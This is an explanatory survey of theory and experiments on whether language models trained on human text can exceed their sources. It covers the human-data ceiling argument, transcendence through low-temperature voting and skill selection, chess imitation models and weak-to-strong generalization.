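# Evidence on whether language models plateau near expert human performance

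## The human-data ceiling and what would count as evidence for it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their skill comes at first from an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. The human-data ceiling is the hypothesis that a model trained on human output cannot do better than the people who produced it. Some researchers expect such a limit because the model learns by copying people.

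Much of the disagreement about this hypothesis comes down to which people, and which part of the training, the speaker has in mind.

### From raw text to a finished assistant

Developers build a model in two main stages. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the main loop of the first stage, pretraining. A neural network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that govern its behaviour. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network predicted the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and the loop repeats on more text.

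Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through a small case. Give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the true next word, "chocolate". Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. Averaging the penalties over all $T$ tokens of a text gives the loss:

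$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This formula has no term for truth or quality. If people often write a certain falsehood, a model lowers its loss by assigning it a higher probability.

Post-training is the work that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook for engineers, sorts it into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction task from pretraining on a smaller set of exemplary answers. In preference tuning, people choose the better of two answers, a second model is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is trained towards answers that the second model scores highly. In the third kind, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt by running a unit test on the code or comparing the result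 with a known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a score and moves towards what scored well. Preference tuning often uses it too. The source of the score is what matters for the ceiling. On a checkable task, meaning one that a program can score quickly, the score does not come from a person's opinion of the answer.

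### The argument and its missing premise

The argument for a ceiling fits in a few lines:

1. Training adjusts the model until its output matches human output as closely as possible.
2. A perfect match would be exactly as good as the people who wrote the text.
3. Nothing else in the making of the model adds ability that the text lacked.
4. Therefore the model cannot pass those people.

The short form of the argument leaves out line 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

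Line 1 describes pretraining accurately. Line 2 is right in one sense. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which people really continue each passage, and text sampled at random from such a model would contain the same mix of insight and error as the original. But people who write online vary in skill, so there is no single human level for a model to match. The model's output also doesn't have to be sampled at random. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) shows formally that a model that always gives the typical answer makes smaller errors than the average person, because it leaves out the random variation in people's answers.

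Post-training comes in at line 3. Fine-tuning on written answers still trains the model to imitate people, but fewer of them. Training on ratings is a harder case, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on ratings of summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he doubts that the human summarisers were aiming at what the raters rewarded. If the effect is real, training on ratings moves the ceiling from what people can produce to what they can recognise. Training on scores from a program removes that limit too, at least on tasks where the program's check is sound.

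### Who advances it, and who rejects it

Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, give the best-known statement of the ceiling in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that imitating humans "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They argue that learning from human ratings is also limited. If an expert approves a cake recipe after only reading it, a model that learns from that approval cannot discover better recipes that the expert undervalues. A report from someone who ate the cake measures the recipe's result. They call scores based on such results grounded rewards, and they expect these rewards to enable AI to exceed human ability.

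So Silver and Sutton do not claim that systems built on language models must stop at the human level. They think the shift may already have started. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

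Sutton was harsher a few months later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He described language models as mimicking people, with no goal and no ground truth, because nothing in the training text defines the right thing to say. Patel replied that imitation at least gives a model reasonable first attempts, which reinforcement learning can then improve, and pointed to a gold-medal result at the Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a proof is computed from assumptions, whereas the empirical world "has to be learned" from the consequences of acting in it. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it. That is a generalisation about the history of the field, and AlphaProof, which did start from human proofs, does not fit it well.

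Opponents of the ceiling argument dispute the inference that a model that learns to predict people will be no better than people. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can list large numbers with their prime factors by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, a researcher writing a results section reports the outcome of an experiment, while the model has to predict that outcome. Improvement well beyond the level of any author therefore still lowers the model's loss.

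This is a sound reply to the claim that training pressure stops at the human level. It leaves open how far a real network with finite size and finite training text will get, and Yudkowsky says that GPT models will not factor numbers of any significant size. A model can also have an ability without showing it. Cunningham imagines a model that has picked up a regularity in astronomical records that no astronomer noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a given date, the model might give the same wrong answer an astronomer would, but if given the start of an observation record to complete, it might get the position right.

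*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises a different objection. It argues that if a language model merely predicts the next token, then at the same level of description a person merely predicts the next sensation. Nobody infers from this that human thought is shallow, so describing how a model was trained settles little about what it can do. The analogy removes a bad reason for believing in a ceiling, but it gives no positive reason to expect models to exceed one.

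### Three ceilings at three heights

"No better than the people who produced it" can mean at least three things. Cunningham supplies exact definitions for part of the range. Write $a(q)$ for the correct answer to a question $q$, $\bar a(q)$ for the model's answer and $\hat a_i(q)$ for the answer of person $i$ out of $n$. The model's average squared error is $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$, and there are several human figures to hold it against:

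| Human standard | Error the model has to match or beat |
|---|---|
| The average person | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| The best single person over all the questions | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| The best person on each question separately | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |

Suppose a hydrologist has a squared error of 0 on questions about water and 10 on questions about insects, and an entomologist has the reverse. With equal numbers of both questions, each person averages 5. A model with a squared error of 1 on every question does better overall than either person, but worse than the hydrologist on water and the entomologist on insects.

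The lowest version of the ceiling is the ability of the average author. If it held, a model would answer medical questions about as well as a typical person who writes online, and would fail the professional exams that such a person fails. This version is weak even before testing, because people tend to write about what they know. For example, the text most likely to follow a hydrology question comes from someone who knows hydrology.

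A higher possible ceiling is the performance of the best individual at each task. A model's breadth of knowledge is not evidence against this version, since a model could know more subjects than anyone alive and still trail the leading specialist in each. If this version is right, successive models will improve towards the best human performance on each task and stop there. Clear wins over the best people, under fair conditions, would count against it. One such win would refute the claim that models can never surpass the best people, but Silver and Sutton's claim about "many important topics and tasks" could still be true after a handful.

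The highest ceiling is recorded human knowledge as a whole. Under this ceiling, a model may outdo every individual by combining what different people wrote, but it adds nothing that the record lacked. Silver and Sutton support this idea with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got from one explanation to the other by running experiments, which no amount of older text could replace. If the ceiling holds, models will produce no new theorems, no discoveries that measurement later confirms, and no forecasts better than the written evidence allowed anyone to make. For this to be testable, "recorded knowledge" must cover only what people have actually worked out. Every theorem already follows from axioms that somebody has written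 down, so if the term included everything that follows from the record, no proof could ever count against the ceiling.

### Pretraining alone, or the whole system

Each of these ceilings could apply to the pretrained model or to the finished product, and evidence about one often doesn't bear on the other. If a finished system wins a mathematics contest, pretraining could still have a ceiling, because reinforcement learning may have made the difference. Pretraining loss, in turn, does not settle whether the finished product has a ceiling. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss measures the raw model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to solve science problems and write code.

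A company's products can improve while its models' pretraining loss barely changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's published loss figures that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The gains of that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason at length before answering.

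Still, a limit on pretraining might also limit the finished system. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the later methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Verma titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", based on experiments with one or a few graphics processors. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do, the finished system's ceiling depends on what the model could at least sometimes do after pretraining.

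The positions therefore make different predictions about finished systems. If human data limits the whole system, performance should flatten near the human level in every domain, including mathematics and programming. On Silver and Sutton's view, models should pass experts first in domains where results can be checked by a program or against real-world outcomes, and stay close to the raters' level where human opinion is the only measure.

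### Low scores, plateaus and the word "expert"

A model that scores 70% on a test where specialists score 85% is below expert level at the time of testing, but whether it has hit a ceiling depends on the scores of earlier and later models. If the last three models scored 40, 55 and 70, the next may well pass 85. If they scored 69, 70 and 70, there is a plateau, meaning a lasting slowdown over successive models. Human data can cause a plateau, but so can a shortage of computing power or a flawed test. A plateau far below or far above the human level is poor evidence that human ability sets the limit.

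"Lasting" is the difficult word. In April 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that progress driven solely by learning from human data was "demonstrably slowing", and OpenAI's loss figures for those years did show only a slow decline, about 0.022 a year by the calculation of Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. From February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Four slow years had looked a good deal like a plateau. (The faster fall does not by itself vindicate human text, since nobody can tell from a loss figure whether the newer models also learned from text that other models generated.)

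The human level is equally hard to define. "Expert" may mean the median holder of a professional licence, a specialist in the exact subject, or the best person in the world, and any of them may work with or without reference books, colleagues and enough time. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Cunningham reports that a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. The best model he could find in 2023 scored 84%, which was far above the human level if the student is the standard but still below it if the medallist is.

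## What theory says a model trained on human text can exceed

Theorists can avoid the dispute over who counts as an expert by fixing a set of sources in advance and working out whether a model that learns from them can outperform the best one.

### Plain imitation scores the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put this question into exact form. They assume $k$ "experts", $f_1,\dots,f_k$, a word that here covers any source of training data, including a bad one. Given an input $x$, such as an exam question or a chess position, expert $i$ produces the output $y$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. Each training example pairs an input with the answer of one expert, picked at random with equal chances. The answers in the training data therefore follow the mixture

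$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

A reward $r(x,y)$ scores each answer, and $R(f)$ is the average reward that $f$ earns over the test inputs. The learner gets unlimited data and may use any function whatever, so minimising the loss leads it to the mixture exactly: $\hat f=\bar f$. Transcendence means that the model scores higher than every one of its sources:

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

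Their Proposition 1 is that a model that samples from the mixture never achieves this. Sampling from the mixture amounts to picking an expert at random for each question and copying that expert's answer, so the model's expected score is the average of theirs:

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

Under these assumptions, a model provably cannot outperform its average source, which is a lower ceiling than most people who believe in one would expect. More data or a bigger network would not raise it. But two of the assumptions are easy to drop. One is that the model answers by random sampling, and the other is that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question.

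### Low temperature turns copying into voting

Sampling temperature, written $\tau$, decides how strongly a model favours its likeliest output. Zhang and colleagues replace each probability $q_y$ with

$$\frac{\exp(q_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(q_{y'}/\tau)}$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. (Deployed language models apply temperature to log-probabilities, which leads to the same limit.) In a mixture, the most likely answer is the one with the highest total probability across the experts. A model near zero temperature therefore gives the answer that would win a plurality vote among the experts, even if that answer has well under half the votes. Proposition 2 states that transcendence holds at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when this winning answer scores higher, on average over the test, than the best expert.

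The voting effect can occur even when the training data comes from one person. Suppose a person knows the answers to a set of questions with four options each, but picks an option at random 40% of the time. That person is right 70% of the time (60% plus a quarter of 40%) and picks each wrong option 10% of the time. A model that reproduces this distribution also scores 70% when sampled at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0.1$ it scores above 99.99%, and its score approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero. The model improves on the person's score by removing random errors, without knowing anything the person didn't.

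Suppose two specialists each know the answers to a different half of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, so each scores 62.5%. On any question, one specialist gives the right answer 100% of the time and the other 25% of the time, so the right answer averages 62.5% and each wrong answer averages 12.5%. The imitator picks the answer with the highest average, so it scores 100%.

The experts don't have to be right most of the time. *Transcendence* gives an example of two experts who both usually err, in opposite directions. Suppose each gives the right answer 40% of the time and a different wrong answer 60% of the time. An equal mixture of their answers is then 40% right, 30% one error and 30% the other, so a vote for the most common answer is always correct. Zhang and colleagues offer this kind of averaging as the explanation for why their chess models achieved higher ratings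 than every player in the training data.

### When the sources share an error

All three examples depend on errors being scattered across different answers, because lowering the temperature makes the most common answer more likely whether or not it is true. Suppose 60% of the sources share a misconception about a question and the other 40% know the truth. A model that samples from the mixture answers correctly 40% of the time. Near zero temperature, it is right 0% of the time because it almost always repeats the misconception.

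Whether voting improves the score on a whole test depends on how many questions most sources get wrong in the same way. For example, a test might have nine questions that 60% of the sources answer correctly, while the rest give scattered wrong answers, and a tenth on which 60% share a misconception and 40% are right. Plain sampling would score 58% on average, and sampling at near-zero temperature, which picks the most common answer, would score 90%. That is much better than the typical source, but if one person among the sources knows all ten answers, the model still hasn't transcended its data.

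### Who writes about what

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the voting effect "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform its best source. They note that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, so a model cannot rely on voting.

Their second route, skill selection, drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. Let $g(i\mid x)$ be the probability that a text about $x$ comes from expert $i$. The mixture becomes $\bar f(y\mid x)=\sum_i g(i\mid x)f_i(y\mid x)$, so a lawyer has more weight on questions of law. For two experts $a$ and $b$, with $r_x(f)$ for the expected reward of $f$ on question $x$, their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both:

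$$E_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

In words, whoever is more likely to have written about a question must also tend to answer it better. For the model to beat $a$, $b$ must do better than $a$ on the questions that $b$ tends to write about, or $E_x[g(b\mid x)(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))]>0$. For the model to beat $b$, the same must hold with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem.

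The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If $a$ is right about everything, $b$ is wrong about everything, and $a$ writes 90% of the text on every question, the condition holds, but the model scores 90% and $a$ scores 100%.

When people write mostly about what they know, however, a model can outperform them without any change in temperature. If each of the two specialists who scored 62.5% writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples from this mixture is right 92.5% of the time. The same selection can also correct the model's answer to the question with the shared misconception. If the informed 40% write about it five times as often as the others, they produce about 77% of the text, and a majority vote gives the correct answer.

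The people who write most about a subject may also know least about it, and Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as examples. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 for characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as fact. Training data that identifies who produced each example can partly protect against this. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) had their system estimate how good each demonstrator was in each situation while it learned to act, and the trained system could outperform the best demonstrator. Web text rarely has such reliable authorship labels.

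### Answers that no single source knew

Both of these routes require that somebody knew the answer, at least some of the time. Abreu and colleagues' third route, skill generalization, covers questions that nobody in the data could answer. In their example, one person knows which city Anna was born in and another knows who the mayor of that city is, but neither can name the mayor of Anna's birthplace.

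They argue that a model might manage it because combining facts can be simpler than memorising the combinations. Suppose a city has ten natives and ten recorded facts about the city itself. That makes 20 single facts and 100 chained ones, each linking a native to a fact about the city. If two experts each know a different five natives and five city facts, each can state 25 chained facts, so the training data can contain 50. A learner that memorises them needs 50 entries, while one that stores the 20 single facts and combines them needs 20 entries plus some fixed overhead for the combining. If the overhead is small, combining is simpler, and it also answers the 50 chained questions that neither expert can answer alone.

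If the same 20 facts are split among ten experts, each with one fact of each kind, the data contain only ten chained facts. Memorising those ten is then simpler than storing all 20 and combining them, so training doesn't favour learning to combine. On this account, a model learns to combine knowledge across people only if individual people already do a fair amount of combining within their own fields.

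The theory assumes that networks prefer the simplest solution, which is only partly true of real networks. In Abreu and colleagues' knowledge-graph experiment, models answered about a third of the questions that required combining knowledge from different experts. They did much better when they wrote out the middle step. Once a model has written the city's name, somebody in the data could answer the remaining question, so selection is enough.

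### Cunningham's model of guessing people

The theorems so far take the experts' answers as given, but Cunningham models where they come from. A question is a list of attributes, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w$. People see the true answers to a few questions, too few to determine every weight, and split whatever remains undetermined evenly. The AI uses the same rule but has no direct access to the world, so it fits weights only to what people write down.

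One of his cases has three weights and two people. Person A has seen the answers to $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$, and person B has seen $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. The new question is $(1,-1,-1)$. With true weights of 5, 2 and 1, which are added here for illustration, the case works out as follows:

| | Weights | Answer to the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Person A | 3, 2, 3 | −2 |
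| Person B | 3.5, 3.5, 1 | −1 |
| AI, if each person records only what they saw | 5, 2, 1 | 2 |
| AI, if both answer every possible question | 3.25, 2.75, 2 | −1.5 |

The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from what the two people chose to write. When they write only what they have seen, the AI gets three independent facts and recovers the truth exactly. When they also write down their guesses, Cunningham conjectures that the AI ends up with the average of their two sets of mistaken beliefs. It then does worse than person A even on a question A has seen, answering 2.5 to $(1,-1,1)$ when A knows the answer is 4.

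In the model, an AI can also do worse than the one person it learned from. If that person records every observation, the AI ends up with exactly their beliefs, but if they record only some, it does worse than they do on the questions they left out because it had less to learn from. An example is a surgeon who publishes a tenth of what they learned in twenty years of operating.

Its last result explains why people can recognise a good answer they could not have written. They judge it using tacit knowledge, which they cannot state. An AI that has learned to predict their verdicts has also learned the weights behind them, and can search for the answer that scores highest.

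Real questions have far more than three attributes, and in a linear world knowledge combines without difficulty. Cunningham concedes that most kinds of model generalise badly when questions have many dimensions. In 2023 he could not name a crisp question that a language model can answer accurately and no human can. His closest candidate was translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, but he knew of no confirmed case.

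### Does predicting an author take more skill than being one?

Yudkowsky's argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is about how much skill good prediction demands, whereas the arguments above treat the model as pooling people's answers. Besides the factoring example, he mentions web pages that list a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A person can write such a page in seconds, but predicting it from left to right requires reversing the function. He also argues that predicting a person's mistake is harder than making it, because the predictor has to work out which mistake the person will make.

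*Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) supports the general claim by defining a class of random processes that a machine with finitely many hidden states can generate but no finite machine can predict optimally. The generator is always in one definite state. The predictor has only the output, so it must keep a running estimate of the generator's state, and that estimate can take infinitely many values.

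It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, compared the minimum memory needed for prediction and for generation in a very simple case, strings of two symbols where each symbol depends only on the one before. The gap was widest when successive symbols were almost independent. But in such a string the past carries almost no information about what comes next, so the predictor needs the most extra memory where it gains the least accuracy.

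Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. A finite model has to use its limited capacity where that lowers the loss most. The most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors may be to run the same faulty reasoning, and their random errors aren't worth predicting. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, invented a version of rock paper scissors to show that the difficulty of perfect performance is little evidence of how capable an imperfect player is. You see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random.

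Yudkowsky answered that *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued only against the claim that training on human text cannot reward abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed with him about that.

Limited computing power also counts in Yudkowsky's favor, though. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) disputes the textbook view that training on likelihood merely matches a distribution, because that view assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to it. For such a learner, applying fixed rules to old data can create useful new information, which the classical theory rules out.

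Christiano compared two ways of using a model to predict how a news story will turn out. You can ask it directly, or ask it to predict how a person would reason about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, and the quality of that reasoning matters more to the model's ceiling than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways.

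Another commenter, titotal, imagined a future GPT trained only on human chess games and argued that it would learn to model a top grandmaster, and that a chess engine built to win would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives the outcome before the events. If the training games name the winner first, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when the prompt says that its side wins. Zhang and colleagues mention a related method, the Decision Transformer, which takes the desired level of performance as part of its input and can then beat the best example it saw. titotal still regarded this as pattern matching on human games. That seems fair as a warning, because a model prompted for a result far beyond anything in the data has to extrapolate, and the training loss doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

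Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that long outputs pose a different problem, because every word a model generates takes it slightly further from the human text it learned on. In one commenter's example, a model playing chess wrongly states that a queen has been captured and then plays on as if it had been. Such errors compound, and the theorems about single answers don't cover them. Others replied that people make the same slips and go back to fix them, so the damage depends on whether a model learns to do that too.

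### Finite data, thin coverage and skills that nobody has

The theorems depend heavily on unlimited data. If the two specialists were replaced with a thousand, each expert on a different thousandth of the questions and guessing among four options on the rest, the right answer to any question would have 25.075% of the probability and each wrong one 24.975%. The vote would still pick the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 4 would still hold. But a learner that only counted answers would need around two million answers to that one question before the gap between the right answer and a wrong one was twice its sampling error.

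Scarce data can also help. In weak-to-strong generalization, a student model learns from a weaker teacher's answers and outperforms the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with exactly the teacher's capacity and traces the effect to finite samples, which prevent the student from reproducing the teacher exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small image-recognition networks and finds that the mechanism depends on the amount of data. With little data, fitting the teacher's errors may or may not harm the student. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can get worse again if training goes on too long. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that more confident predictions can help the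 student, which fits the results on low temperature.

Coverage is a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that every expert could have answered every input, but after about move 15 nearly every chess game is new, so there are no votes to count and the model has to treat similar positions as the same. Most questions that a doctor or engineer faces in a working day are new in the same way. Sometimes the text lacks the information needed. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) derives upper bounds on how well any model can recover meaning from text alone. On one task, working out which pronoun a speaker had dropped, the bound was 94% accuracy. Models trained on web-scale data did little better than the baseline of 85%. Such a bound would hold however skilled the writers were, because it comes from what the text leaves out.

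The vote also has a limit that more data cannot remove. If no source gives the right answer to a question, that answer has zero probability in the mixture, and sampling at near-zero temperature will never produce it. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Combining facts gets a model further, but only to conclusions whose parts somebody already had. The remaining case is a skill that none of the sources has. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill discovery", and their framework does not cover it.

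## Experiments that train models on people or teachers of known skill

Engineers who train systems by imitation do not usually expect them to outperform the people or programs they copy. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that an imitator is "not in general intended to outperform the expert". To test whether it can, experimenters need to train it on people or programs whose skill is known. Chess is suitable because every regular player on a large chess site has a rating.

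### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang and colleagues used games from the chess site Lichess, whose public archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion games. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters each, called ChessFormers, on games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training data didn't include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

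Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three strength levels. Zhang and colleagues had rated those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play on Lichess against bots that imitate people. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, they would score about 95% and 76% respectively against the best players in their data. The models outplayed those players only at low temperatures, as the theorem about plain sampling predicts. This refutes the idea that a model logically cannot beat the people it imitates. But those people were weak players, and the model limited to 1000 would still lose more often than it won against the lowest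 of the three Stockfish levels.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in a game the improvement arises. They took 100 games that the 1000-limited model had played at temperature 0.001, and at every move they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to just under 40%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, in some of which the chance of winning rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the voting explanation, since a weak player often plays sensibly until making one blunder.

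They found that low temperature also improved the scores of ordinary language models on a reading-comprehension test. This supports the claim that low temperature removes errors, but it cannot show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text, because the study had no scores for those people.

### What happens when the sources are stronger

The ChessFormer trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players were too alike. They think a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random errors. If so, averaging the moves of many 1500-rated players cannot show how a 2000-rated player would move.

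To check, they sampled a million games from each dataset and measured how much the players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. The choices varied most in the 1000-limited data and least in the 1500-limited data, as the hypothesis predicts. But the comparison covers only three datasets, and raising the rating limit changed the players' skill as well as the diversity of their choices. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

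Network size could also explain the failure. The two models that surpassed their data reached about the same rating, although their sources differed by 300 points. A network of 50 million parameters may be unable to play much above 1500 when it learns from text alone. All three models were the same size, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a larger imitator, with 210 million parameters, on a billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher. When it always played its most likely legal move, it reached a rating of 1837 against Stockfish. Further training on games by players rated 2200 or higher raised this to 1890. These ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, which differs from the Lichess scale, so they don't show whether the model played better than the typical player in its training data. The data also had no maximum rating,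 so it included players far above the cut-off.

For comparison, Badanin cites a 270-million-parameter network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves and reached a Lichess rating of 2895 without looking ahead. Since a network of roughly this size can evidently play much better than the human imitators, the larger imitator is more likely limited by its training signal than by its size. However, evaluations also provide more information per position than a single human move.

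None of these experiments trained a model only on the world's best players and then tested it against them, so they do not show how far imitation can take a model when its sources are already strong. That case matters most for judging whether models plateau near the best human performance.

### Simulated experts who know a fixed share of the facts

Abreu and colleagues could vary the diversity of the sources directly, because they invented both the facts and the experts. They took the structure of part of Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace every name with a fictional one. This gave them about 25,000 entities, such as people and places, connected by 54,500 facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older pretrained model, which could not have seen these facts before. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and had random errors in the rest, such as the wrong person or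 country. The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into short paragraphs, and the model had to complete statements such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature zero. About 20 experts give the right answer to each question, and the other 80 or so are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level. The result also depends on having enough experts, because with only a few, one expert's mistake can be as common in the text as the truth.

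Because real people often share misconceptions, Abreu and colleagues also tested specialisation. They divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert a different accuracy in each field, with an overall accuracy of only 1% or 10%. An expert whose accuracy in a field was $s$ wrote down a fact from that field with probability

$$p=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$$

At $\alpha=1$, experts write nothing about fields in which they know nothing. At $\alpha=0.8$, the lowest value in the experiment, they write down a fifth of the facts they come across in those fields. If an expert knew 1% of all the facts perfectly and nothing else, about 95% of the statements they wrote at this value would be false.

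With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge, and it fell as experts wrote more outside their fields. It is less clear from this experiment whether specialisation also overcomes misconceptions that most people share. In the procedure that Abreu and colleagues describe, a false belief is still a random substitution in one expert's knowledge, so the non-experts don't share an error that the specialists could outweigh.

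Combining facts from different experts was much harder. This test used a newer model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and each expert covered a single field. The training text contained the individual facts and 80,000 chained facts, such as the head of government of the place where someone died. One expert knew both links in each training chain, but each test chain needed links from two different experts.

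| Condition | Accuracy on chains that no expert knew |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts also reworded in several ways | 37% |
| Model names the middle entity before answering | over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, so missing facts do not explain the low scores. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of chained examples in training, as the argument about simplicity predicts, but the experts could supply only a limited number. Rewording the chained examples didn't help, and preliminary tests suggested that a bigger model would not help much either.

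### Strong students with weak teachers

Training on a crowd is one way to surpass a source. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried another at OpenAI, with a single weaker teacher. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels. This is the student.
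4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it can do with good teaching.

They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{larger model taught correctly}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the correctly taught model 80% and the student 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

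The students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, across models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. How much they recovered depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Plain training on the teacher's labels | With the best modifications |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | About half with a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as student; about 25% with the smallest teacher | Nearly 80% |
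| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | About 30–40%, but only with help from the correct answers |

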